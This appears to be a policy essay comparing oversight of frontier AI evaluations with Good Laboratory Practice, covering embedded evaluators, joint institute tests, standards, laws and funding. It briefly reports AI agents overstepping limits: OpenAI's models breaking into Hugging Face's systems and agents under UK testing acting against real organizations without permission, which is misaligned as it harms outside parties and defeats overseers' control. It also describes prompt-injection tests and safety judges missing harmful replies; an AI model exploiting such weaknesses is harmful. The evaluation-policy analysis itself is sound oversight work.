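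OpenAI's rules bar Apollo from publishing information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule is partly sensible, because a casual remark may be wrong and a formal attestation gives readers a statement that the company has to stand behind. The attestation resembles the signed assurance that a principal investigator gives a study director, but the investigator signs for their own work, whereas OpenAI decides whether to confirm what its employee said. If an engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored a warning, the company may refuse to attest to it, and Apollo would then need to find the warning in the records.

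Employees may also worry about saying too much. OpenAI has dismissed researchers it accused of sharing confidential information with METR, an accusation they deny. Whether or not the accusation is true, the case gives other employees a reason to be careful around evaluators, including those the company has invited in. A clear written rule about what staff may tell evaluators would help, because without one the cautious choice is to say little.

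### Working on the developer's equipment

A contract laboratory has its own animals, balances, computers and archive, and it controls the work of any staff the sponsor sends. In an embedded evaluation, the evaluators instead go to the sponsor and work on its machines. At OpenAI, they also need the company's approval before they can come in.

There are good reasons for this too. Apollo itself proposed that evaluators analyse training data on computers controlled by the developer, because that is the easiest way to stop the data from leaking. Thieves can target evaluators, and METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in the year. The key was only for public models, and METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but a future theft could expose a developer's training data if the evaluator held a copy.

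The drawback is that evaluators depend on the company they are evaluating for almost everything they need. If OpenAI supplies the wrong checkpoint, as it did when it gave AISI a badly configured version of GPT-5.5, the evaluator may not be able to tell. If the monitoring records are incomplete, an evaluator will have trouble noticing what is missing. The developer might also be able to see what evaluators search for on its devices, whereas GLP sponsors don't normally watch a pathologist choose the next slide.

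Evaluators can reduce this dependence. Transluce may run some of its own tools and tests on OpenAI's models, so it doesn't have to rely only on the company's results. METR can sample checkpoints from the training run, which is better than reading a summary of how those checkpoints behaved. An evaluator could also plant a few known examples of misbehaviour in the records and check whether the company's monitors find them, much as a toxicologist includes a positive control.

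Keeping the evidence is harder. A GLP laboratory would archive the raw data, but Transluce's staff have only temporary desks at OpenAI, and most of the records they study will presumably stay on the company's computers when they leave in January. If someone disputes their findings in 2028, checking them will depend on whether OpenAI has kept the files and is willing to show them. Few people could repeat a test on an unreleased checkpoint inside OpenAI, although Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

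## Joint tests by national AI institutes

An embedded evaluator needs the developer's permission, but a government institute can test an open-weight model without permission because anyone can download and run it. Since 2024, a network of these institutes has run joint tests, mostly on open-weight models. Several institutes examine the same model using a shared method, which makes these tests the closest thing in AI to a multi-site GLP study.

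The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the network would be renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The network has published three joint exercises, all meant mainly to improve testing methods.

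### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model on public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the scores they recorded on school mathematics problems and on a reading test in which some questions have no answer.

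| Institute | Mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | Reading (SQuAD 2.0), F1 score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 82.7 |

On the mathematics test, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Their scores still differed by more than 5 percentage points, so they shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to different limits on answer length and to differences in the software that extracts the final answer. After the corrections, Singapore's error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so most of the errors it had first attributed to the model came from the test.

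The reading scores differed because the US team asked the model to reason and spent time improving its instructions, while the other two teams gave basic instructions. Both approaches are legitimate, but the US team's comes closer to measuring the best the model can do. With a study plan, the teams would have had to choose between them beforehand. The institutes discussed preregistration, in which testers agree on their methods before they collect any data.

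### The same questions in ten languages

The second exercise is the best documented. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the network tested whether models' safeguards work outside English. Singapore led the exercise, and Japan helped lead the multilingual part. The network tested Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2 in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

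The full set had 699 prompts. Four hundred came from the AILuminate benchmark, split equally among privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Another 48, from a Japanese dataset, were requests for private or sensitive information. The other 251 were prompt injections, which are meant to make a model ignore its earlier instructions and, for example, reveal a password. The Cantonese and Farsi teams used only part of the set.

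Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages and sent the responses out for scoring. Canada scored Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, Australia scored Mandarin, and Singapore scored Malay. France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea each scored their own language. The GLP equivalent would be a study in which one laboratory doses all the animals and sends the slides to pathologists in seven countries.

The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, using both people and software, and native speakers checked the results. Translators had instructions to leave computer code, ciphers, numerals and personal names unchanged, and to keep technical terms in English unless they knew the official equivalent. Some errors still got through. In Malay, a request to "forge" someone's handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds more innocent. A model that refused the first and agreed to the second might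 seem less safe in Malay only because the question had changed. The Telugu team worked from English translations of Japanese prompts, so it inherited any mistakes in the English.

A third language model, the automated judge, rated whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. Human annotators then answered the same questions, and their answers overrode the judge's when they differed. Farsi and Telugu had only one annotator each. The annotators could see which model had written a response and how the judge had rated it, and Japan's team recommended hiding both in future. The universities in CLARITY-BPA, by contrast, did not know which rats had received the chemical.

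On average, humans found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, and the models were weakest against prompt injections.

The judge disagreed with the humans on more than 5% of responses in six languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%). In the most common type of disagreement, the judge accepted a response that began with a warning and then gave harmful help.

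Japan's detailed figures are more worrying than these percentages, because they show that a judge can agree with people on nearly all responses and still be a poor safety check. Japan's annotators read 800 responses to the AILuminate prompts, 400 from each model, and found 111 unacceptable. The judge caught 52 of those and missed 59, with no false alarms. It still agreed with the annotators about acceptability 93% of the time because most of the responses were acceptable.

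### Why the annotators disagreed

Annotators in different countries sometimes gave similar responses different marks. One model gave much the same answer in English and French when asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright enforcement, but only the English annotator thought it was too vague to act on. South Korea's four reviewers often disagreed with each other and occasionally with their own earlier decisions.

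The scoring guide also caused trouble, because the same behaviour could pass in one language and fail in another. One model explained how to make fake news videos of a public figure and added a warning against doing so. The Cantonese annotator marked this acceptable because the guide seemed to require that rating, but found the rule questionable. Annotators in other languages rejected responses that combined a warning with harmful help.

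Copyright law also affected the scoring. The Cantonese annotator judged responses by Canadian law, under which T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had been out of copyright since 2016, so a prompt meant to tempt the model into infringement no longer did. But scoring was probably not the main reason results varied by language, because Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote.

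Australia and Japan also ran the Mandarin and Japanese tests, on slightly different computing set-ups, to see whether the set-up changed the results. These reruns were the exercise's best chance to compare sites directly, but Vij and colleagues don't compare them with Singapore's results. Japan's section of their report says that prompt injections in Japanese succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time, so the model resisted about 36%. The main text puts the weakest results in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at around 50%. The computing set-up, the scoring method or rounding might explain the gap, but a reader can't tell which.

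### Agents and their tools

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two parts of the exercise. Singapore led tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, with 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools in each language. One agent passed an average of 46% of these tasks and the other 23%. Two automated judges did worse than the one in the second exercise. Depending on the language, one disagreed with humans on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%.

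Translating the software created a new kind of error. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool the agent needed, the tool could fail. Canadian testers found that agents seemed better at resisting malicious hidden instructions in Farsi than in English, but they thought this was because the agents had trouble using the Farsi tools, so a broken test can make an agent look safe. The testers expect the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get more capable.

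The UK led the other part, on cyberattacks. Three members ran these tests: the UK, Australia and the European Commission's AI Office, according to the Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They gave two openly released models 119 hacking puzzles, starting with the same settings and then changing one at a time. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes.

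Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, had a larger effect. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's score by about 39% on the easier set of puzzles. The other model was less sensitive, probably because two other settings restricted it to more likely words. Two institutes could therefore agree on a temperature and still get different results if they overlooked those settings.

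Faults in the test setup, not the models, caused some failures. The instructions for one puzzle gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of one agent's ten attempts to fail. On the easier puzzles, a keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. Seah and colleagues suggest that testers consider leaving out tasks that repeatedly fail for this reason.

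### How the exercises compare with GLP

The institutes came closest to GLP in having a common plan. In the second exercise, they shared the prompts, translation rules and scoring guide. For a separate cyber test, they also agreed in advance how to prompt the model, which saved time compared with the first exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). However, the institutes kept refining their safety definitions during scoring and added a "not applicable" category. These changes were sensible, but Vij and colleagues mention no signed amendment of the kind GLP requires.

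As far as the reports show, no single person was responsible for the whole study. Singapore's institute led the second exercise, and the report lists 46 contributors but no director. Each language section names the institute that wrote it but no individual, so it is unclear whether each site had a named person in charge. The institutes may have settled this among themselves, but an outsider with a question about the Telugu scores wouldn't know whom to ask.

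The institutes recorded many deviations, though not systematically. Both reports acknowledge translation errors, faulty tools and disagreements between annotators, but mostly as general limitations, without assessing how each one affected a particular score. Some departures from the rules are left unexplained. Translators were supposed to leave personal names unchanged, but the Cantonese and Telugu prompts contained translated or transliterated names, and the models answering in Cantonese sometimes misidentified the person. Under Good Laboratory Practice, a study director would have had to either approve an exception or assess the effect on the results.

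The reports describe no independent inspection. Institutes did spot checks in the second exercise, and in the third, Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's scoring in English. These checks are useful, but the institutes that did them were all taking part in the study.

Unlike CLARITY-BPA and the outside testing of GPT-5.5, each of the two larger exercises produced a single joint report. The reports still contain contradictions that an auditor should have caught. In the report on the third exercise, the summary of the cyber tests names the wrong model as the one sensitive to temperature, and Canada and France give the same agent different overall pass rates in English, 57% and 60%. In the report on the second, the judge and the humans disagreed on 8.3% of French responses according to the main text, but agreed about acceptability 97% of the time according to France's section.

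A GLP report must also identify the test item. Vij and colleagues name their two models but conceal which one got which score, and Seah and colleagues don't name theirs. Nobody outside the network can repeat the third exercise on the same models.

### The best practice document of July 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance for outside evaluators around a meeting in Seoul, described in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* covers tests scored by software and deals with several of the problems the institutes had run into. It recommends that evaluators decide what they want to measure, write a protocol, and number each version of the test. They should keep full logs, including the model version, the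 company serving the model and all settings, and check automated judges against human judgements on a representative sample.

When evaluators adjust a protocol to get better results, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the scores. This record is similar to a GLP amendment. They should also make the adjustments using different questions from those used for the final score. Otherwise, an evaluator could keep rewording the instructions until they happened to suit the test. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and the rest for the final test.

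The guidance doesn't recommend that evaluators name one responsible person or submit to inspection. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which describes what members had agreed by early 2026, does call for quality assurance even when resources are limited. It gives the example of reading transcripts to look for problems, which evaluators can do without separate quality assurance staff.

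The document also doesn't cover how to interpret results or test agents. The institutes had some of their worst trouble with agent tests, and members plan to work on agents next. Two members, the Korea and Singapore AI Safety Institutes, had already continued testing agents on their own, as their *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes.

### When governments do the testing

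No company commissioned these exercises, so the institutes had no sponsor who might ask for softer wording or take its business elsewhere. Much less depended on the results, too. The network warned readers not to take the second exercise as evidence that a model was safe to release. Testers have little reason to invent data when the results won't decide whether a product is approved, which may be why nobody arranged an inspection.

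However, governments have interests of their own. France scored the French responses of a model made by a French company, and annotators could see which model they were scoring. Nothing suggests that France favoured the model, but hiding the models' names from the annotators would have removed the doubt. The American institute, CAISI (2026), has said it will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

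Putting one person in charge is also harder. A study director can refuse to use a contract laboratory, but an official in Singapore can't give orders to the Kenyan government. The institutes could still agree to give one person the final say during an exercise. GLP already works in government laboratories, including the FDA's own in Arkansas.

The AI network has no equivalent of GLP's national inspections, so a government that doubts a result has to trust the other members or repeat the test. An easy first step would be for a member that did not take part in an exercise to compare the draft report with the raw data. Nine of the ten members took part in the third exercise, so only the United States could have done this.

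## Standards and laws on who may evaluate AI and on what terms

The institutes needed no permission to test open-weight models, but evaluators of an unreleased model must agree terms with its developer. Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated each contract separately. Since 2025, evaluators, the European Union and several US states have begun to write general rules about who may do this work, what they may see and who gets the results.

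### The evaluators' own standard

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organizations that test AI, published AEF-1, a list of minimum conditions for outside evaluations. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) names eight founding members of the forum, including METR, Transluce, SecureBio and the research institute RAND. It also reports that the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under EU law, has endorsed key provisions of AEF-1.

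SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has described how it applies each part. It asks the developer for a version of the model as close as possible to the one going on sale, and another without safety filters or safety training. If its access was too limited to judge something, it has to disclose this in its public report. It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. It takes money from some companies to cover its costs, but never on terms that depend on the result. The developer sees the report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but it can't remove a finding for being unfavorable. SecureBio also tells readers whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

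Some of SecureBio's practices go beyond AEF-1. It keeps one set of test questions entirely private and compares a model's scores on those with its scores on the rest. A model trained on the shared questions should do suspiciously worse on the private ones. This is a better safeguard than a contract that forbids such training, although SecureBio has that too.

AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest are weaker. They require people to stand aside if they or their immediate family own shares in the company being evaluated, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. But Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, sees "glaring loopholes". He imagines a founder who gives his sister his shares in an AI company, leaves, and sets up an evaluator with money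 from their father, who also backed the company. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers like this one. He adds that the standard lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies secret, and that it doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator, though evaluators must disclose ownership by a competitor.

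The forum could easily write rules to close most of these gaps, such as a cooling-off period and a requirement that donors declare their holdings. But few people know how to evaluate a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a developer or expect to, so a very strict rule might leave nobody to do the work. Bak-Coleman's point about future access is the hardest to address, because an evaluator that takes no money from a developer still wants to be invited to test its next model, and AEF-1 has no remedy for that.

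On 18 September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let evaluators work inside their companies, the forum published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They set five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. No frontier developer should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.
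2. Each developer should embed several organizations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and speak directly to the company's board. Redaction should have a time limit and protect only a few interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
4. Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether through lawsuits or loss of funding.
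5. Evaluators should see what the company's own senior risk assessors see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

These terms are stricter than the ones evaluators have since obtained. Transluce has said its access at OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's. On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it might not meet the rule about other significant business.

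The letter and AEF-1 are binding only through contracts. The three early adopters of AEF-1 that the letter cites (METR, Transluce and SecureBio) are all founding members of the forum. Evaluators also judge for themselves whether they have met the conditions.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. The chapter's main rule on outside evaluators is that signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026).

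The Code lets a developer do without an outside evaluator in two cases. The first is when its model is about as safe as, or safer than, an existing model with acceptable risks. The second is when it has searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The developer runs the search and chooses the evaluator, but its report to the AI Office must include any outside evaluator's available report or explain why it had no evaluator, so a half-hearted search would at least leave a record with a public authority.

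The Code calls for "appropriate" access, which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes". A developer and an evaluator could easily disagree about what that requires. AEF-1 isn't much more precise, since it asks for "sufficient technical access" to assess whatever the evaluator is studying. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels to match the Code's three phrases.

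| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer discloses | When it might suit | The Code's phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers ("black-box" access) | Basic facts, such as a list of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also see the probability of each word and some internal activity, and train the model further on the evaluator's own data | More detail, such as how the developer ran its own tests | A large jump in capability | The state of the art |
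| AL3 | Also see and change all the internal activity, and set the objective for further training | Full internal test reports and transcripts | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results | More innovative processes |

Deeper access helps because black-box testers can only sample a model's answers. If a model gives a dangerous answer to some question once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who asks it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer. A tester who can see the model's output probabilities may be able to estimate the risk directly, and one who can train the model further may be able to bring the behaviour out. The paper counts access to versions without safety filters, and even to the model's raw written reasoning, as black-box. By that definition, most of the outside testing described in the GPT-5.5 system card was black-box.

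The Code also treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got about one week. They think testers usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones in three weeks or less. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, and 15 working days with GPT-6.2 Astra between receiving access and delivering its final report. A longer evaluation can delay a release, and the developer may change the model in the meantime, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra.

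The three levels give both sides a common vocabulary but don't specify which level a developer owes. The developer would still judge whether its new model is a minor update or a large jump. The suggestion that AL3 might suit a release that depends on the results is also awkward, because ideally every evaluation before release could affect the decision. The Code could fix this by tying each level to something measurable, such as a score on a set of dangerous-capability tests. The AI Office is still gathering ideas on closer access, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations.

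### Illinois, California and Connecticut

Illinois has gone furthest in the United States. Its Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in May 2026 and its House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The bill became law in July as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2028, each must hire a third party to conduct an independent audit every year.

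The developer chooses the auditor and can pay it, but can't make the fee depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that earns large consulting fees from a developer could also audit it.

The developer must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. It can require the auditor to read the material on the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. The lead auditor signs the report, which must describe any material deviations from the law and list the auditors' conflicts of interest. A GLP study director would find much of this familiar, but would worry about having to leave the raw data with the sponsor.

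The report goes to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removes as far as those concerns allow. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer can still make these redactions. (Another clause exempts unredacted reports in the officials' possession from freedom of information requests, so the drafters seem to have expected them to obtain some.)

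The audit is also narrow. Each developer has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on that framework and related reports, but doesn't have to test a model. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess risks, but the Act doesn't appear to require any particular amount of outside testing. Like GLP, the audit mainly concerns whether a company followed its procedures, so a developer with a dangerous model could pass if its framework was weak enough.

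California and Connecticut have started by setting up state approval of AI evaluators. California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets organizations apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for designation as independent verification organizations. Applicants must show expertise, independence and documented methods. Another new California law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May, sets up a pilot in which the state can select up to five such organizations to assess AI systems against its own risk standards.

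No developer has to use any of the five organizations. A company that wants an evaluation will presumably choose the organization and pay for the work. Connecticut lets a company that passes use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case. This could attract developers, but it also gives them a reason to look for the most lenient organization.

Kalkar and colleagues list these laws alongside several proposals, including the FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July.

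| Law or bill | Does a developer have to use an outside evaluator? | Who decides which organizations qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer, within the Act's rules on competence and independence |
| California SB 813 | No | Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | No | Department of Consumer Protection |
| FRONTIER AI Act (not yet law) | Yes, every six months, for the largest developers | Department of Commerce |

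Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor but has no agency to approve auditors, while California will approve evaluators but doesn't require anyone to hire them. The federal bill would combine the hiring requirement with official approval. Choosing an organization that California has approved would be a sensible way for an Illinois developer to show that its auditor is competent, but neither state requires this.

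### How much a developer should have to show

Developers have generally wanted to decide for themselves when to use outside evaluators. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, describes an approach in which a company's own staff assess what a model can do and whether its safeguards are good enough. Outsiders can support either assessment "where appropriate", by confirming the company's results or adding expertise it lacks. In their own safety policies, Anthropic and Google DeepMind similarly promise outside evaluations "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible".

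The developer has the most to lose from a bad result, so if it decides when an outside test is appropriate, the public can't tell whether it left a test out because the test was pointless or because it feared the result. There are still reasons to give the developer some discretion, since a minor update may not deserve a month of outside testing and the developer knows best where its own expertise runs out.

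Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outsiders to examine the whole company, including its security, internal use of AI and how it makes decisions about safety. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which measure how much confidence a reader can place in an auditor's conclusion. (The three access levels for the EU Code measure only what the evaluator can see.) At level 1, the best practice as of January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information and rely less on the company's word. At level 4, they could rule out serious deception by the company.

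The paper recommends level 1 for all frontier developers now, and level 2 soon for the most advanced. It concedes that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so no auditor can now promise to detect a developer determined to lie. It also calls for every conclusion to carry conditions and to lapse when they no longer hold. For example, an audit might lapse when the developer retrains the model. Conditional conclusions would suit AI better than a GLP report, which describes a chemical that stays the same.

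*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock and colleagues, argues that evaluators should get any additional information they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to withhold it, which the developer should share. It recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. If a serious concern remains unresolved, it says, evaluators should take it to the board and eventually to a government body. To show what goes wrong without such terms, the paper cites a six-day investigation at OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. The investigators could not query the model involved, and had so many records to examine that they relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable.

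### Security

The best argument for restricting access is that evaluators might leak something dangerous or valuable. Charnock and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. Word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. Someone who studies a safety filter closely learns how to get past it. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry one company's ideas to another.

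Developers can reduce most of these risks without refusing access. They can keep the model on their own servers and let evaluators work through an interface or on site. They can issue accounts that expire, limit each evaluator to the files needed for the task, and log what everyone opens. Evaluators on site may overhear things unrelated to their work. Vetting and cooling-off periods can make evaluators less likely to pass on what they remember.

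The authors conclude that such measures can probably manage the risks, and point out that banks and drug makers routinely let outsiders in. That seems right for most evaluations, but a bank inspector can't leave with something that would help someone attack a power grid. Thieves have already stolen one of METR's access keys, and agents that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing acted against real organizations without permission. Evaluators therefore need to prove that they can contain a model as well as keep information confidential. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a public or independent body check the security of evaluators and their staff, and withdraw approval from any that mishandle information. Developers would also find it harder to use security as an excuse to keep evaluators out, because they would no longer be the only judges of whether an evaluator is safe to let in.

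### Who should pay

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay the evaluator directly. It costs taxpayers nothing, and the two sides can start work quickly. But an evaluator who wants the next contract has a reason to be lenient. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. Kalkar and colleagues fear the same problem in AI. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many evaluators are small, which makes them more dependent on each client. Illinois forbids a developer to pay more for a good result, but it doesn't forbid switching to another evaluator the year after a bad one.

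Kalkar and colleagues prefer a pooled fund. Every company that needs evaluation would pay a compulsory fee based on its size and the complexity of its models. An independent administrator would choose the evaluator and pay it for finishing agreed stages of the work. A company could object that an evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, but it couldn't pick its own. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable report or for finding more failures. Part of the money would be reserved for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block.

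The model for compulsory funding is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies and gets its money from fees they must pay by law. Drug companies similarly pay fees that fund the FDA's reviews. A voluntary fund would be weaker. Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Meta's platforms. The trust keeps the money separate from the company, but the board still depends on Meta to add more.

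A compulsory pool needs a law, and nobody has passed one. The pool could also be too slow to keep up with leading developers, which release a new model about every two months. Under the proposal, evaluators would submit detailed plans, a committee would compare them, and the administrator would award the work. To save time, the administrator would probably have to approve a list of evaluators in advance and assign them in rotation. Thousands of companies support the accounting board, but a pool for frontier AI might get most of its income from five or six, so it could lose a large share if one went bankrupt or refused to pay.

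Public money would free evaluators from the industry altogether, and it already funds the government institutes. However, taxpayers would then pay to check products from which private companies profit. Governments can also cut budgets or change priorities after an election, and may not be able to match the salaries that developers offer. Kalkar and colleagues allow for some public money alongside industry fees. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, has long been funded by both the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers, and its scientific committees work separately from these sponsors. Public funding doesn't guarantee agreement, as the CLARITY-BPA programme showed.

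Donations are a fourth source, and METR relies on them. They avoid fees from the developer, but a donor may own shares in one.

A pool addresses the worst problem better than the alternatives because it removes the developer's control over both the choice of evaluator and the payment. An evaluator funded by donations or public grants may still soften a report in the hope of being asked back. If an administrator assigns the work, the developer has less power to reward a friendly evaluator or penalize a critical one. Until a law establishes such a pool, developers could adopt part of the arrangement by agreeing to let a third party pick evaluators from a list.

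### Who inspects the evaluator

A GLP sponsor also chooses its laboratory and pays it directly, so direct payment doesn't necessarily discredit an audit. But public inspectors check the laboratory's work, which is how the FDA caught Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories. The audit provisions of the Illinois Act don't assign anyone to inspect an auditor's files. An auditor could write a plausible report without ever reading the developer's records, and the state would receive a redacted copy.

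Brundage and colleagues want lawmakers to create an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit body with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues describe how such a body might work. It would review a random sample of evaluations, plus those that had serious consequences or drew credible complaints. If it found an unsupported conclusion, the evaluator would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. The body would approve evaluators only for particular kinds of work, as GLP authorities do with laboratories.

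Inspectors would have no settled methods to inspect against. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but few exist for AI safety. Kalkar and colleagues suggest beginning with what an inspector can already verify, such as staff expertise and record-keeping, and adding approved test methods as researchers validate them. GLP inspectors likewise check how a laboratory ran a study, not whether it was the right test. An inspector could already compare an AI evaluator's transcripts with its published scores. California and Connecticut will each soon have an agency with a list of evaluators, and either agency could require evaluators to undergo such an inspection to stay on its list.
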